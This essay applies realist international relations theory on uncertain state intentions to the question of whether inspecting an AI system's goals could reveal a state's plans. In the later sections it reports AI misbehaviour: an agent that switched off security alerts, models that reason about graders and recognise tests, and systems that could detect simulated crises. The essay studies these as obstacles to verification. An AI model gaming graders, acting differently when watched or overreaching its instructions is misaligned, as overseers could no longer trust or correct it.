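# Would Verifiable AI Goals Make State Intentions Knowable?

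## Capabilities, intentions and AI goals

Realism is a family of theories in international relations that explain states' behaviour by their power and insecurity. Realists start from *anarchy*, which in this field means that no authority stands above states to protect them or enforce their agreements, not that there is chaos. A government that fears a neighbouring state has no police to call and has to rely on its own forces and whatever allies it can find, so governments watch each other closely.

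States can learn a good deal by watching each other's *capabilities*, the means to harm or resist others, such as forces, weapons and industry. They learn much less about *intentions*, what a state plans to do in given circumstances. (Saying that a state plans or fears something is shorthand for the people who decide on its behalf.) In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato (2015) uses "intentions" more narrowly, for plans about threatening or using force over the medium to long term, and argues that great powers cannot be confident about each other's plans. Realists like him attribute much of the rivalry between states to this uncertainty.

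If AI systems came to plan and carry out state policy, and outsiders could inspect those systems' goals, then outsiders might be able to inspect part of a state's intentions, much as they can now inspect its missile launchers. Whether they could depends on what an intention is, what an AI system's goal is, and how much of the intention the goal determines.

### Two rivals and a defensive missile

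Suppose two states, A and B, share a border and distrust each other. A stations 200 missiles near the border and announces that they are defensive, intended to destroy the bridges and roads that an invading army would use. B counts the launchers in satellite photographs and works out the missiles' range by tracking test flights with radar. B learns A's capabilities this way, but its government most needs to know when A would fire. The evidence does not show that, because the same missiles could destroy bridges if B invaded A, or B's airfields at the start of an invasion by A.

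B would also like to know A's *motive*, its underlying reason for acting. A security-seeking state wants safety, while a greedy state wants gains even when it is safe. Even if B learned A's motive, it would still not know A's intentions, because the same motive can lead to different plans. A security-seeking A that expects an attack might plan to strike first out of fear, and a greedy A might plan to do nothing for ten years because it thinks it would lose. Rosato likewise writes that a state in search of security may pursue it peacefully or may plan to eliminate its rivals.

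Intentions can also change over time. A *current intention* is the plan a state has now, and a *future intention* is the plan it will have after rethinking. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the standard statement of the problem, points out that leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind themselves or their successors to keep accepting it. Leaders change their minds, new leaders come to power, and new opportunities and dangers arise. Even if A's president truthfully says that he has no plan to attack, B still has to wonder about the next president.

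A could promise never to fire first. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, describe a *credible commitment* as a pledge about future action that adversaries believe the state will keep. No court can make A keep its promise, so B needs other reasons to believe it, such as what A would lose by breaking the promise or something A has done that makes breaking it difficult.

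If B finds no such reasons, it will probably build its own missiles as a precaution and also call them defensive. A's government then faces the same puzzle about B. Both states are less safe than before the first launcher arrived, though perhaps neither wanted a war. This is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Jervis contrasts it with ordinary life, where a household can put bars on its windows or move to a safer district without alarming its neighbours. States seldom have such harmless options.

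Jervis's historical example is the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. The Germans knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel. This example is less clear-cut than the missiles. Jervis thinks the British were half right, because Germany did intend to use its navy against them. Real rivalries tend to mix unfounded and well-founded fears, and the governments involved have trouble telling them apart.

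Jervis uses a story from Rousseau, the Stag Hunt, to show how doubt can do damage even where nobody has bad aims. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can desert to catch a rabbit. Each hunter ranks the possible outcomes in the same way:

1. everyone stays and they share the stag;
2. he catches a rabbit while the others stay;
3. everyone chases rabbits;
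4. he stays while another deserts, and he gets nothing.

When Jervis applies the stag hunt to states, the possible outcomes are mutual disarmament, being armed while the rival is disarmed, an arms race, and being disarmed while the rival is armed. Both sides prefer mutual disarmament. But a hunter who doubts the others will still chase the rabbit, and if he voices his doubts, he gives the others a reason to do the same. Trustworthy information about what the others plan to do would help a great deal, which is why people who worry about war are interested in the prospect of reading a rival's plans.

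### What an AI model is

Current AI models are neural networks. A network consists of a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, and a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a satellite image, an order) into an output. Developers set the weights through *training* rather than by hand. They run the model on many examples or tasks, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the outputs score better. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, states that developers must be able to specify which outputs are desirable, either with a set of examples or with a reward, such as winning a board game. Developers can also change how a finished model behaves by training it further, which is called *retraining*, or by replacing it with a new model.

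A *model specification* is a document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. A *principal* is a person or body whose instructions the AI system follows. A system in a defence ministry might have several principals at once, such as the company that made it, the ministry that configured it, and the officer using it.

An *AI goal* is an outcome or rule that a trained system steers towards across many situations. The goal can differ from the system's specification because training adjusts the model's weights according to scores rather than copying in the specification's text. Patell and Guest list writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications as one way the United States could show restraint. If A did this and published the text, B would have another written promise. To learn the goal itself, B's experts would have to examine the system's behaviour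 and internal workings, and they would need good grounds for trusting what they found. A *verifiable goal* is one that a rival, as well as the owner, can check with justified confidence.

The question is what a rival would know about a government's plans if it could reliably read the goals of the AI systems that government uses.

### Three roles for AI in a state

What an AI's verified goals show about a state's intentions depends largely on the job the government has given the AI. Suppose state B has verified that one of state A's AI systems has the goal of defending A's territory and never firing first.

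- If the system is an *adviser*, it analyses and recommends, and officials decide. B now knows which way the advice leans. It does not know whether A's generals follow the advice, or whether they ask for it on the questions that matter.
- If the system is an *executor of orders*, officials decide what to do and the system does it, for instance by running the missile batteries. B now knows how the system would carry out an order, and that it would refuse an order to fire first. That is solid information about these batteries. It tells B little about which orders A's leaders mean to give, or about missiles that human crews control.
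- If the system is a *decision-maker*, officials hand it an area of policy and it chooses actions without anyone approving each one. The goal then does much of the work that a leader's intention does in other governments, and B learns the most.

The boundaries between these roles are not sharp. An executor that receives a broad order ("keep the border secure") has to break it into steps, which involves many small decisions. An adviser whose recommendations nobody checks comes close to deciding. A government may also give different roles to different systems, or move one system between roles from week to week, so B would need to know a system's current role as well as its goal.

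### The roles governments give AI in 2026

Governments in 2026 use AI mostly for advice and increasingly to carry out tasks. So far, AI decision-making exists mainly in plans, and those plans concern domestic administration.

Military staffs have had *decision-support systems*, programs that process data to help a person decide, since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). Early systems relied on intricate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that these systems can now help identify friendly and enemy forces, route units and generate possible courses of action, though most are still in research and development and only some have been deployed.

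One system in use is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military. It puts battlefield data, intelligence reports and surveillance footage on one map. It also uses Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, to recommend what to hit and with which weapon, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war*. Humans still make the final decisions, at least formally. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels that the AI puts on objects in images. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said of the 2026 war with Iran that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in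 warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how, and how far, US forces use these tools in Iran. It also says that both sides in Ukraine use AI to process data and select targets.

It is harder to judge how much the human decision amounts to. GZERO Media cites reporting that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, an average of about one every 90 seconds. Many officers can check targets in parallel, and planners may have picked many of them months earlier, so the average does not prove that anyone approved a strike in a minute and a half. But it is a reason to worry about how carefully people reviewed the targets. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House warns that people may rely too much on the system and fail to double-check its recommendations. The pace may rise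 further with the tool described in Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*.

Researchers call this kind of over-reliance *automation bias*, and they call distrusting a machine even when it is right *algorithm aversion*. Both affect what a rival could infer, because the more A's officers defer to their adviser, the more B could learn from the adviser's goal about what A will do.

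The clearest case of AI advice at the top of a government comes from the United Arab Emirates. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*). In September 2026 the cabinet approved a "Cabinet AI Advisor", in which 32 specialised AI advisers analyse policies and legislation, assess their effects and make recommendations (WAM, the state news agency, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages*, 2026). One specialist interviewed by WAM stressed that the system would not replace ministers' judgement or accountability (*Emirati experts*, 2026).

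Executors do more routine work. *Agentic AI* usually means systems that carry out chains of tasks, while a chatbot answers one question at a time. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Emirati minister for cabinet affairs, compared it to an extra team member "who executes the tasks you assign" and said his ministry had about 140 such assistants, according to WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) lists the first four agents the Emirati government unveiled, which handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. In the United States, an agent that a Pentagon team developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the team leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools,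 has reached 1.5 million users, according to Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. That figure does not show how many users give the AI tasks and how many only ask it questions.

The Emirates again supply the boldest statement for the third role. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed gave the government two years to shift half of its work to agentic AI, with the aim of "autonomous execution and decision-making", in the words of the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The strategy that the cabinet approved in November keeps the 50% target but speaks of models "supported by" agentic AI, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This weaker phrase could cover many cases in which AI only gives advice. These are all targets from official announcements, and the agents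 the government has named handle tasks such as purchasing and tax.

An AI that decides questions of war and peace is therefore still hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues, who interviewed senior national security figures, say one open technical question is what would enable AI to surpass people at devising strategy and negotiating. Several interviewees thought that how quickly institutions adopt AI would matter more than the technology itself.

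Even if the supposition holds and B can reliably read the AI's goals, A's intentions could stay hidden for three reasons. First, the people who command the AI (its principals) may have plans of their own and may give it orders that nobody could predict from its goals. Second, A's government could retrain or replace the AI after B's inspectors leave. Third, any goal leaves policy discretion, meaning choices about what to believe, which options to consider and when to act, so an AI that aims only to defend A might still find reasons to move first against B.

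## Why realists say intentions cannot be known

Realists make a stronger and a weaker version of the claim that intentions cannot be known. The University of Chicago political scientist John Mearsheimer argues in *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that states can never be certain of one another's intentions because intentions, unlike weapons, are inside leaders' heads.

The claim that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions is hard to deny, but it does not by itself explain rivalry. People cannot be certain what their neighbors will do next year either, and most don't fortify their homes. Mearsheimer gets from uncertainty to rivalry by adding other assumptions, chiefly that states are armed, care most about survival and have no higher authority to protect them. Under those conditions, he argues, even a small chance that another state means harm is enough to make governments afraid.

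Mearsheimer sometimes puts this more strongly. *The Gathering Storm*, his article about China's challenge to American power in Asia, says that states cannot know even with a high degree of certainty whether a rival wants to overturn the existing order. In an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (Mearsheimer 2006), he called future intentions "simply unknowable". He also accepted that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

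Sebastian Rosato (2014) goes further, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither the domestic characteristics of states nor their behaviour is a reliable basis for judging what they intend. *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Rosato 2021) develops this argument into a theory called *intentions pessimism*, which holds that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions.

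Suppose B's government puts the chance that A means no harm at 99%. Mearsheimer's claim would still be true, because 99% is not certainty. But B would be a counterexample to Rosato's claim that a great power that weighs its evidence properly will almost never become that confident. Evidence could therefore refute Rosato's claim but not Mearsheimer's.

The distinction between current and future intentions is Rosato's own, and he gives three reasons why a great power cannot be confident about either:

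1. **Access.** The plans sit in the minds of a few leaders, who do not share them.
2. **Reliability.** Outsiders can observe a state's declarations, interests and actions, but these fit both benign and malign plans.
3. **The future.** Plans change, and nobody can observe a plan that leaders have not yet made.

*International Security*, which had published Rosato's 2014 article, later printed a debate about it in its *Correspondence* section (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). The four critics, Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen, had each spent years defending a kind of evidence that Rosato dismisses, so their work bears on different parts of his argument.

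### Access: plans in a few heads

Rosato argues that the access problem applies to open societies too. In his Belfer Center brief, he writes that even in the United States, a handful of people hold the plans for using force against major rivals. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked.

Kydd had argued since the 1990s that modern democracies make policy in the open, so a foreign government can watch the legislature, the press and the budget to see whether the country wants more than safety. Rosato replies that this openness does not extend to war plans. The Suez crisis of 1956 supports him, since British and French ministers secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt and hid the agreement from their own parliaments and from their closest ally, the United States. But Kydd's argument is mainly about a state's motive, and the Suez plot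 does not show that outsiders were wrong about the broad aims of Britain or France. An open society may well reveal what its people want and will pay for while concealing a particular operation.

A state may also have no settled plan to discover. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions*, which examines how much outsiders can learn from published Chinese texts, suggests that Beijing has probably not yet set precise goals for some dates beyond its current five-year plan. Even senior party officials may not know what outcome they ultimately want. In that case, a spy who could hear all their conversations would learn only that they had not decided.

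The access problem would be different if an AI system decided policy, because the system's choices would come from weights stored on computers. An inspector could in principle copy and study those weights, which nobody can do with a president's mind.

### Reliability: clues that fit both stories

Without access, B has to infer A's plans from what A's government says, what A wants and what A does. Rosato's argument about this inference is the most detailed of the three, and most of the critics' work is about it.

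*Declarations* are the weakest clue. A government planning an attack has good reason to sound peaceful, because its victims may then relax. A peaceful government may sound aggressive to deter others. Rosato adds that all states follow the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's advice to conceal their capacities and plans until they are ready. Even that advice is ambiguous. The Asan Forum points out that Deng's best-known formula, about hiding capabilities and biding time, also includes the instruction that China should still do something.

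Scholars still disagree about how to read Beijing's statements. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*, debate an article that finds continuity of intentions in official Chinese texts. Critics reply that, even if Beijing's goals have stayed the same, its operations have grown faster and its tolerance of risk has risen along with its capabilities. Both sides can read the documents, but they still disagree about what China will do.

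Rosato objects to treating interests as a better guide to intentions, because observers find it hard to work out what a state wants. Even with the archives open, historians still dispute whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union sought security or domination in Europe. And observers who knew a state's motive would still not know how it planned to act on it.

Haas and Owen both proposed ways around this problem. Haas argued that leaders judge other states largely by ideological distance and expect less danger from governments that share their principles. Rosato replies that great powers have often fought powers that shared their ideology. His main example is the First World War, in which he counts Germany as one of five liberal great powers. The example is weaker than he makes it, because Woodrow Wilson took the United States into that war to make the world "safe for democracy" and so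 evidently did not regard the Kaiser's Germany as a fellow liberal state. Rosato's other point, that nationalism is stronger than shared ideology, needs more than one war to support it.

Owen argued that citizens and institutions in liberal democracies restrain leaders from fighting other states that they recognise as free. Rosato answers that leaders can get round these restraints because they have a reputation for expertise, they see secret information, and the public gives them authority over security. He adds that democracies are no more peaceful than other states overall. But Owen's theory concerns how democracies treat each other, and there the record of peace is much better, though scholars still dispute what causes it.

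*Actions* should be the hardest clue to fake. Glaser, himself a realist, had argued that a state can show it is a security seeker by limiting its arms or by buying weapons that are good mainly for defence. This is informative because a state that hoped to conquer its neighbours would be giving up the means to do so. Mearsheimer grants that the idea works in theory but doubts that anybody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and Rosato cites the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, where governments tried and failed to do so. A's 200 missiles pose the same problem, because they could hit an invader's bridges or B's airfields. Great powers also need a mix of weapons for their many missions, so they can rarely buy only defensive ones to send a message. Deep cuts in arms are rarer still, because they may leave a state exposed and make it look irresolute.

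Joining international institutions is another action that might reveal peaceful aims. Rosato says that the major security institutions have neither required members to renounce force explicitly nor allowed penalties against those who break the rules. This is too strong for the United Nations, whose Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force and lets the Security Council impose penalties. But the five permanent members, the states that matter most for his argument, can veto any penalty against themselves.

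Rosato argues that a state's past conduct is also a poor guide to its intentions. It would be a good guide only if the state still had the same leader, with the same goals, and the same domestic politics and international setting.

Rosato's case has a gap, however. A clue that fits both benign and malign plans may still fit one better, and several such clues can add up. Suppose B starts with even odds that A is benign, then finds five independent clues, each twice as likely if A is benign as if it is malign. The odds double with each clue, reaching 32 to 1, so B should be about 97% confident that A is benign. Rosato considers this line of argument in *Against Optimism*, the chapter of his book where he examines six optimistic arguments, and rejects all six as logically and empirically flawed.

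The dispute depends largely on whether the clues are independent. If A's government arranged all five to lull B, they are worth little more than one clue, and the odds stay near 2 to 1. Five clues from different sources, some of them embarrassing or expensive to A's government, would be much harder to arrange. Rosato is right that a great power should suspect staging, but it does not follow that everything it sees is staged.

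### The future: plans nobody has made yet

Rosato thinks future intentions are much harder to know than current ones. He says a government may revise its plans because its leaders change or change their minds, the balance of power shifts, new technologies appear, or countries realign diplomatically. Mearsheimer adds that it is almost impossible to know who will lead any country in five years, let alone what that person will think about foreign policy.

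Optimists answer that current intentions are at least a guide to future ones. Haas and Owen's work gives this some support, since a constitution or ruling ideology usually outlasts the current cabinet. Rosato also rejects this argument, because he thinks second-hand information is even less reliable about future intentions than about current ones.

France and Germany are a difficult case for Rosato. They went to war with each other in 1870, 1914 and 1939, and today neither government prepares for a war against the other. Realists often credit the American military presence in Europe. They may be right, and if so the peace depends on a protector that could leave. Even so, French officials seem confident about German intentions for some years ahead. Unless they are mistaken, his "rarely if ever" has at least one exception, or he must say that the two no longer count as great powers competing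 for security.

### Five pairs of supposed friends

Rosato tests his theory on pairs of great powers that supposedly came to trust each other, which ought to be hard cases for it. The four historical chapters of his book cover five such pairs, two of them in the chapter on the early interwar years. Each pair is known for at least one act of cooperation.

| Great powers | Period | An act of cooperation |
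|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 1871–90 | a secret treaty of 1887 promising neutrality in most wars |
| Britain and the United States | 1895–1906 | Britain accepted arbitration of Venezuela's border |
| France and Germany | 1919–30 | the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Germany accepted its western border |
| Japan and the United States | 1919–30 | the 1922 naval treaty limiting battleship fleets |
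| Soviet Union and United States | 1985–90 | the 1987 treaty abolishing a class of missiles |

Rosato concludes that in every case the two governments remained acutely uncertain about each other's intentions and kept competing for security. Irfan (2023), reviewing the book in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, finds the historical work diligent and notes that the uncertainty sometimes led to crises that threatened war.

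This is a sensible way to choose cases. If trust failed even between the states most likely to trust each other, it is unlikely to develop elsewhere. But continued competition is a poor measure of distrust between two states. Britain went on building battleships after its rapprochement with the United States, but mostly because of Germany. Private documents in which leaders express doubts about a partner are better evidence than the size of their fleets.

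The end of a competition is just as hard to interpret. As Irfan describes it, Rosato argues that Britain and the Soviet Union stopped competing with the United States because they ran short of resources. A state that lacks the resources to compete will stop whether or not it trusts its rival, so optimists cannot use these two cases as proof of trust. Irfan also thinks we can learn little about great powers from the Soviet case, since the Soviet Union was ceasing to be one.

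Mearsheimer and his interviewer had the same dispute in 2006. The interviewer argued that Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, had reassured the West step by step, for example by cutting forces suited to surprise attack, until it became very hard to believe he was hiding aggressive plans. Mearsheimer answered that Western fears faded because the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe collapsed, and then the Soviet Union itself. The case has never settled the argument because the two explanations overlap in time. But collapse cannot explain the earlier part of the change, because Western leaders had begun to warm to Gorbachev even before he announced his large troop cuts in December 1988, and the Berlin Wall did not open until nearly a year after that.

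Irfan also questions the theory because Rosato locates intentions in the minds of a few leaders and then speaks of the intentions of states, without explaining how leaders' intentions combine into a state's. If A's president wants peace and his generals want a quick war, knowing what either side wants would not tell B which will prevail.

### What leaders and intelligence services look at

Rosato asks whether the evidence could justify confidence about intentions, while the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how people in government actually use that evidence. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she examined some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: how the Carter administration viewed Soviet intentions as détente collapsed, how the Reagan administration viewed them at the end of the Cold War, and how the British viewed Nazi Germany's before the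 Second World War.

Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. On the *behaviour thesis*, they judge by its costly actions, meaning those that use up significant resources the state cannot recover. Her examples are pulling out of a foreign military intervention and joining a binding international organisation. On the *capabilities thesis*, they judge by the rival's military strength. On her own *selective attention thesis*, the evidence used depends on who is observing, because people notice the evidence that suits their beliefs and their jobs.

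The documents strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two. Political leaders often relied on their own theories, expectations and needs. They sometimes ignored costly signals and paid more attention to vivid information, meaning information that was personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's military inventory, which they were organised to monitor and analyse, and used it to predict intentions.

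After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed like a man who would keep his word. This impression made Chamberlain fairly confident about a rival's intentions, and he was wrong. Since leaders do sometimes feel confident, Rosato's claim has to be that they rarely have good grounds for confidence, and Chamberlain is a good example of that.

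Her findings also matter for readable AI goals. A report on the goals of a rival's AI would be dry and technical. Intelligence analysts might learn to use it, but even good evidence would not help much if a president set it aside after one warm conversation with the rival's leader.

### Ukraine, 2022

The Russian invasion of Ukraine is the best recent test of the claim that intentions cannot be known, because American and British officials described the plan in public before it happened. In November 2021 the director of the CIA, William Burns, travelled to Moscow to warn the Russian leadership against an attack. In early December the *Washington Post* reported an American intelligence finding that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January the British Foreign Office said that Moscow was looking to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named a candidate. Russian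 officials denied the allegations, and in mid-February they announced that some units were returning to base. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv was a target. The invasion began six days later.

The Americans could not have learned from the troops at the border alone that Russia planned to invade Ukraine in 2022. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and had not invaded. The Americans knew because they also had information about what Russia's leaders meant to do with the troops. How they and the British got that information is still largely secret.

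Other governments doubted the conclusion until very late. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French services had thought a conquest of Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. They had reasoned from Russia's interests, one of the methods Rosato calls unreliable, and it misled them. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that talk of imminent war was spreading panic.

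Washington and London correctly judged that Russia intended to invade Ukraine, but they misjudged military capabilities. Many American officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Realists would expect the opposite, since they think weapons are easier to measure than intentions.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence against any claim that nobody can discover what leaders are planning. Only a few men in Moscow knew the plan, yet foreign intelligence services found out a good deal of it. Mearsheimer's statement that states can never be *certain* still holds, but only because Biden's conviction, though strong, fell short of certainty. The case is less of a problem for Rosato's theory, which concerns confidence that intentions are benign over the medium to long term. American officials instead became confident that a plan was hostile, a few months before Russian leaders carried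 it out.

### Finding a plan and finding none

A state can more easily discover that a rival has a hostile plan than establish that it has none. A large attack needs orders, fuel, field hospitals and briefings, and a spy who finds these has evidence that a peaceful government would seldom produce. A government with no such plan leaves no comparable evidence, so a state can search one ministry after another and still wonder about the offices it has not searched.

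Suppose, for illustration, that A is preparing an attack in 100 of 1,000 situations like B's. B's intelligence services find signs of preparation in 60 of those 100 and raise a false alarm in 18 of the 900 peaceful ones. When they report signs, A is preparing an attack in 60 of 78 cases, or 77%. When they report nothing, A is still preparing one in 40 of 922 cases, or a little over 4%. A warning therefore raises the estimated risk nearly eightfold from 10%, while the absence of a warning cuts it by only somewhat more than half.

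Silence is much less reassuring when a hostile plan is ten years away, because hardly anyone has begun to prepare and there is little to detect. If B's services would notice only 5 of the 100 hostile plans, their silence leaves the risk at 9.7%, almost unchanged. Yet B's defence ministry needs to know about these plans, because an air-defence system ordered today may take a decade to build. Reassurance has to hold for as long as the decisions that depend on it, whereas a warning of attack can be useful even if it holds for only a few weeks.

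Deception makes intentions harder to know. A government with a hostile plan has strong reasons to look peaceful, so other governments should discount peaceful signs. Peaceful governments also bluff, as Rosato says, but few would write a detailed invasion plan for a foreign spy to steal.

However, this asymmetry depends on how well B can detect plans, not on logic. If B's services could detect 99 of the 100 hostile plans, with the same number of false alarms, finding nothing would reduce the risk to about one in 900. Ordinary intelligence cannot come close to this detection rate for plans that exist only in a leader's mind. An AI system that decided policy might be different, because its goal would be present in its weights before any military action began. The goal could also be a general rule, such as never firing first, that covers situations nobody has yet considered. B's experts could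 then examine the system even when A was doing nothing, but this would help only if their search would almost always find a hostile goal when one existed.

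## What reading an AI's goals would involve and reveal

Rosato's access problem would be easier to solve if an AI system decided policy for state A, because experts from state B could ask to examine the file that holds its weights. They would first have to decide what to look for, since people use "the AI's goal" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "the AI's goal"

Suppose A's defence ministry gives an AI system control of the 200 missiles near the border.

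- The *written specification* is the developers' text, which here tells the system to defend A's territory and never to fire first.
- The *training objective* is the score that training pushes up. A's engineers ran the system through a million simulated border crises. It earned points for territory that A still held at the end, and it lost many points if it launched before an attack had begun.
- The *disposition* is what the trained system tends to do across situations. In the simulations, enemy radar crews usually switched off their sets just before attacking, to hide their positions, and the scoring program counted the attack as begun from that moment. Launching then saved territory and cost no points, so training produced a system that launches when B's radars go silent.
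- The *current instruction* is the order the system is working on. This morning an officer typed, "Make sure nothing crosses the river bridge before Friday."

The system's goals differ from what people in A intended, although nobody there meant any harm. The specification forbids a first strike, but a power cut at B's radar stations would trigger one. The officer wanted a roadblock, but the system might carry out his order by destroying the bridge, which B would probably take as the start of a war.

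Milder gaps of this sort occur in practice. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a user told one of OpenAI's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how graders would mark its outputs, a sign that it had picked up the training objective as well as the goals in its specification, though the effects on its behaviour seemed modest.

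B would learn something different from each of the four. The specification is a declaration, and it has the weakness Rosato finds in all declarations, because A can publish one text and train on another. The training objective is better evidence because it would show B what A's engineers rewarded, but B's experts would discover the fault with the radars only if they thought to check how the scoring program timed an attack. The officer's instruction will be out of date by Friday. The disposition determines what the missiles would do in a crisis, including which orders the system would carry out or refuse, so it is the AI goal B needs to read.

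Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, also define goals by what a system does. They argue that advanced AI could allow an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions of years, so they ask how the institution would check that its AI systems were still loyal. On their definition, a system has a goal if it systematically picks actions that are good at achieving it and its failures are accidents rather than attempts to defeat the goal. B could therefore read A's goal correctly and still suffer from A's mistakes. For example, a system that aims never to fire first may mistake a flock of birds for a missile and fire.

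### What inspectors could do with an AI but not with a leader

A network's weights can be copied exactly, so B's experts could start the same system a thousand times from the same state, and no copy would remember the others' tests. With a president, they can only watch one person, who knows they are watching. If the system really makes A's decisions, testing copies of it removes most of the access problem, because B no longer depends on what a few people choose to reveal.

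Finnveden and colleagues think the obvious way to check a system is to simulate important situations it might face later and see how it behaves. B's experts would write a crisis scenario, feed the system the radar tracks, messages and orders it would receive in a real crisis, and record what it did. They would then reset it, change one detail and run it again. Most of the tests should cover high-stakes situations, and the testers can begin with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if they find reason for suspicion.

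Tests of this kind would help with Rosato's reliability problem, which is that a state's actions usually fit both benign and malign plans. Foreign analysts can observe a government only in situations that actually arise, since no leader would let a rival watch him make hypothetical choices beforehand. A government with aggressive plans will behave well in most of those situations. Testers can choose situations in which a peaceful and an aggressive AI system would act differently, such as a simulated week in which B's air defences are down, its allies are busy elsewhere and A could win easily.

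B can also observe an AI system in far more crises than a historian can observe a leader. Suppose the system never fires first in 3,000 simulated crises. If it were disposed to fire first in one crisis out of every 1,000, it would have only about a 5% chance of this record, so B can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. A historian may have only three crises from which to judge a leader, and a leader who starts a war in half of his crises has a one in eight chance of getting through three without starting any. The larger sample helps only if the simulated crises resemble real ones and the system behaves in simulations as it would in reality.

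Finnveden and colleagues also describe a method halfway between testing a mind and examining it directly. With unlimited digital copies of a person, testers could hold many thousands of conversations with him, each with a different partner, some stressful and some relaxed, while programs monitored his brain activity for signs of lying. Chamberlain judged Hitler trustworthy after one visit. B's negotiators could repeat the same first meeting with an AI ten thousand times, vary who attended, and compare the answers. An AI that was pretending would have to keep up the pretense in every meeting.

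Inspectors can also try to find out why a system did what it did, because a computer running a network can record every intermediate number. If the system held fire in a simulated crisis, they would want to know whether it did so because no attack had begun or because it had worked out that the crisis was a test. Finnveden and colleagues call the second a red flag, at least where the system seems likely to act differently depending on whether it is being tested. They also suggest changing a system's beliefs directly to see what it does when convinced that nobody is testing it. Anthropic has done something similar with Claude Opus 4.6. When its researchers suppressed the internal patterns that go with recognising a test, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful requests, according to a passage of Anthropic's report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

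Inspecting A's AI would help most with Rosato's third problem, future intentions, because the disposition that would produce A's later plans is already in the weights. The findings of B's experts would hold only as long as A kept the system unchanged.

### When the inspector comes from a rival state

Finnveden and colleagues have in mind an institution that checks its own systems. It holds all the files, can choose designs that are easy to read, and can spend as much as it likes. Its testers are at least as capable as the system they test, so they would notice any flaw that gave the test away. B would have no right to any of this. If A's AI is a generation ahead, it might spot clues in B's simulations that B's experts could not see.

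Trained networks may also be as hard to read as brains. Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced systems with compact source code that others could check line by line. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum essay on how AI systems might make promises that others believe, notes that recent progress has come mostly from training in larger and more complex environments, and much less from understanding how intelligence works. It adds that nobody could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that researchers have mostly failed to understand even a worm with 302 neurons, despite having a full map of its connections. The essay cites Rosato among the theorists who trace conflict to the lack of reliable commitments, and gives reasons to doubt that AI systems would automatically do better. People at least share an evolutionary history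 and are strongly adapted to dealing with one another, while two systems from rival laboratories might have very little in common.

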